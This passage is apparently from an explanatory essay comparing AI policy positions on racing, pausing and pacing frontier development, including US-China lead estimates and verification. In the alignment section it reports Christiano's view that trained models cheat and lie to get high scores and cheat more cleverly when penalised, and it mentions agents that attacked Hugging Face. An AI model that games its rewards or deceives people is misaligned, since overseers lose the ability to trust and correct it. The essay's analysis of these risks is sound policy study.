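Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause comes from fear of China and how much from his hopes for AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which suggests he would have doubts even about a universal one.

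### Tools for slowing down later

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asks for less than Amodei does. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and Willison lists Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Its central request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the signers want the ability to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

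People who disagree about alignment can sign such a letter, because the ability to slow down is valuable to anyone who is unsure. In the worked example, suppose racing is equally likely to add 10 or 30 points to the chance of losing control. A government that has to commit now should slow down, because the expected loss is 0.30, against 0.35 for racing. If it could start by racing and switch safely once it knew the true figure, it would keep racing if the figure were 10 points and slow down if it were 30. The expected loss would then be (0.25 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.275, lower than for either commitment.

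The calculation assumes that the warning comes early enough and that developers can then slow down sharply. Christiano doubts both. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. The signers could answer that the tools for slowing an industry down don't exist yet, so they have to be built first under either policy. They could also point out that a company can't easily stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, the same game that can trap countries in a race.

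A more practical difficulty is that pacing AI development requires a way to measure its progress. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how badly they predict text, as a possible guide for pacing. Perplexity would be easy to track, but it would miss most gains from unhobbling.

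### A dispute about the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, also oppose a race, but they don't share the forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI methods are improving quickly but dispute what that means for the economy. A new method has to become a useful product, and organisations have to adopt it and then change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too.

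They therefore see less need for drastic policies of any kind. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse. They worry that restricting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also expect people to control AI in many ways besides alignment, including audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

AI research is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor because AI companies can adopt their own models immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Claude's fast-growing share of the work at Anthropic shows this. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research would still leave most of the delays outside the laboratory in place. That is a good answer about economic growth, but a weaker one about AI systems that cause harm before anyone has adopted them, as the agents that attacked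 Hugging Face did.

### The positions side by side

| Position | Accepts fast progress? | Difficulty of alignment | View of China | Trust in the state | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Solvable with enough time | A rival that must not win | High; wants the US government in charge | Lead, lock down, then negotiate |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Serious enough to make a race dangerous | A rival that can sabotage and be deterred | Relies on states' self-interest | Deter any bid for monopoly |
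| MIRI | Yes, with an uncertain date | Unsolved; failure would be catastrophic | A necessary partner | Relies on inspection rather than trust | Halt by international agreement |
| Amodei, late 2026 | Yes | Solvable with care and more time | A rival to keep behind and a possible partner on safety | Wants regulators who can block models | Slow down and keep export controls |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Yes, as a possibility to prepare for | No shared estimate | Part of an international effort | Asks the US government for help | Build the tools to slow down |
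| Narayanan and Kapoor | In methods, but not in the economy | One form of control among many | Adoption matters more than a short lead | Wary of concentrated control | Resilience |

### What evidence could settle

The dispute over the size of the American lead is the easiest of these to study. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances. The second figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese competitors. The Institute estimated that this should give the American companies a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

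By these figures, slowing down would reduce the American lead less than it first seems. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and each adds a little over three months to the lead if all four are worth the same. If American companies gave up half their computing power and China still gained six and a half months by following, the lead would shrink to about three months. Giving up three quarters would eliminate almost all of it. According to ChinaTalk, delaying releases would reduce the lead even less, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

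A test of this estimate is already under way. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that will support the view that much of their progress depends on American work. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because distillers may have found a way around the safeguards.

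Governments can also test verification before they have to rely on it. Evaluators' work inside American companies is a useful trial, though an easier one than inspection by a rival state. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they chose themselves, the United States and China will find it much harder to open their laboratories to each other. Inspecting chips and power supplies would expose fewer secrets, so limits on training will probably be easier to verify than limits on research.

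Alignment is the most important dispute and the hardest to settle. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Researchers can check whether a remedy that works on one generation of models still works on the next, and repeated failures should make Aschenbrenner and Amodei less confident. Successes would be less decisive for MIRI, which worries about systems smarter than the people checking them, and nobody can safely test a remedy on such systems to see who was right.

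Evidence has already changed some minds. Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast progress, said after the Hugging Face attack that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Mowshowitz (2026) reports that, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed but can't solve the problem alone. Amodei reversed his position partly because of a faster trend, so a forecast of progress can influence policy. But Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same progress and the same attack.

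### What evidence can't settle

People with perfect forecasts could still disagree about how bad each outcome is. Giving rival dominance a value of 0.5 means treating Chinese control of the world as half as bad as losing control of AI. Someone who values political freedom above almost everything might choose 0.8, which would justify racing at a much higher risk. Someone who thinks a country can recover from foreign domination but not from extinction might choose 0.2. Bauschard argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Better evidence about what China's leaders would do could reduce this disagreement, but it can't settle how much people should value freedom.

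Delay also has a downside. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to millions of deaths. If that loss were valued at 0.05 in the worked example, racing would be the better choice as long as it added less than 20 points of risk, instead of 15. People who give great weight to future generations would resist this adjustment, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a short delay.

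Some people may not regard the loss of human control as the worst outcome. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If such a person rated the harm of losing control at 0.25, an extra 30 percentage points of risk would add only 0.075 of expected harm, half the gain from racing. The same pessimistic probabilities that favored slowing down would then favor racing.

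People also disagree about who has the right to take these risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei agrees that self-regulation alone is not enough and wants a public agency with the power to block models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, taking the decision away from both companies and regulators.
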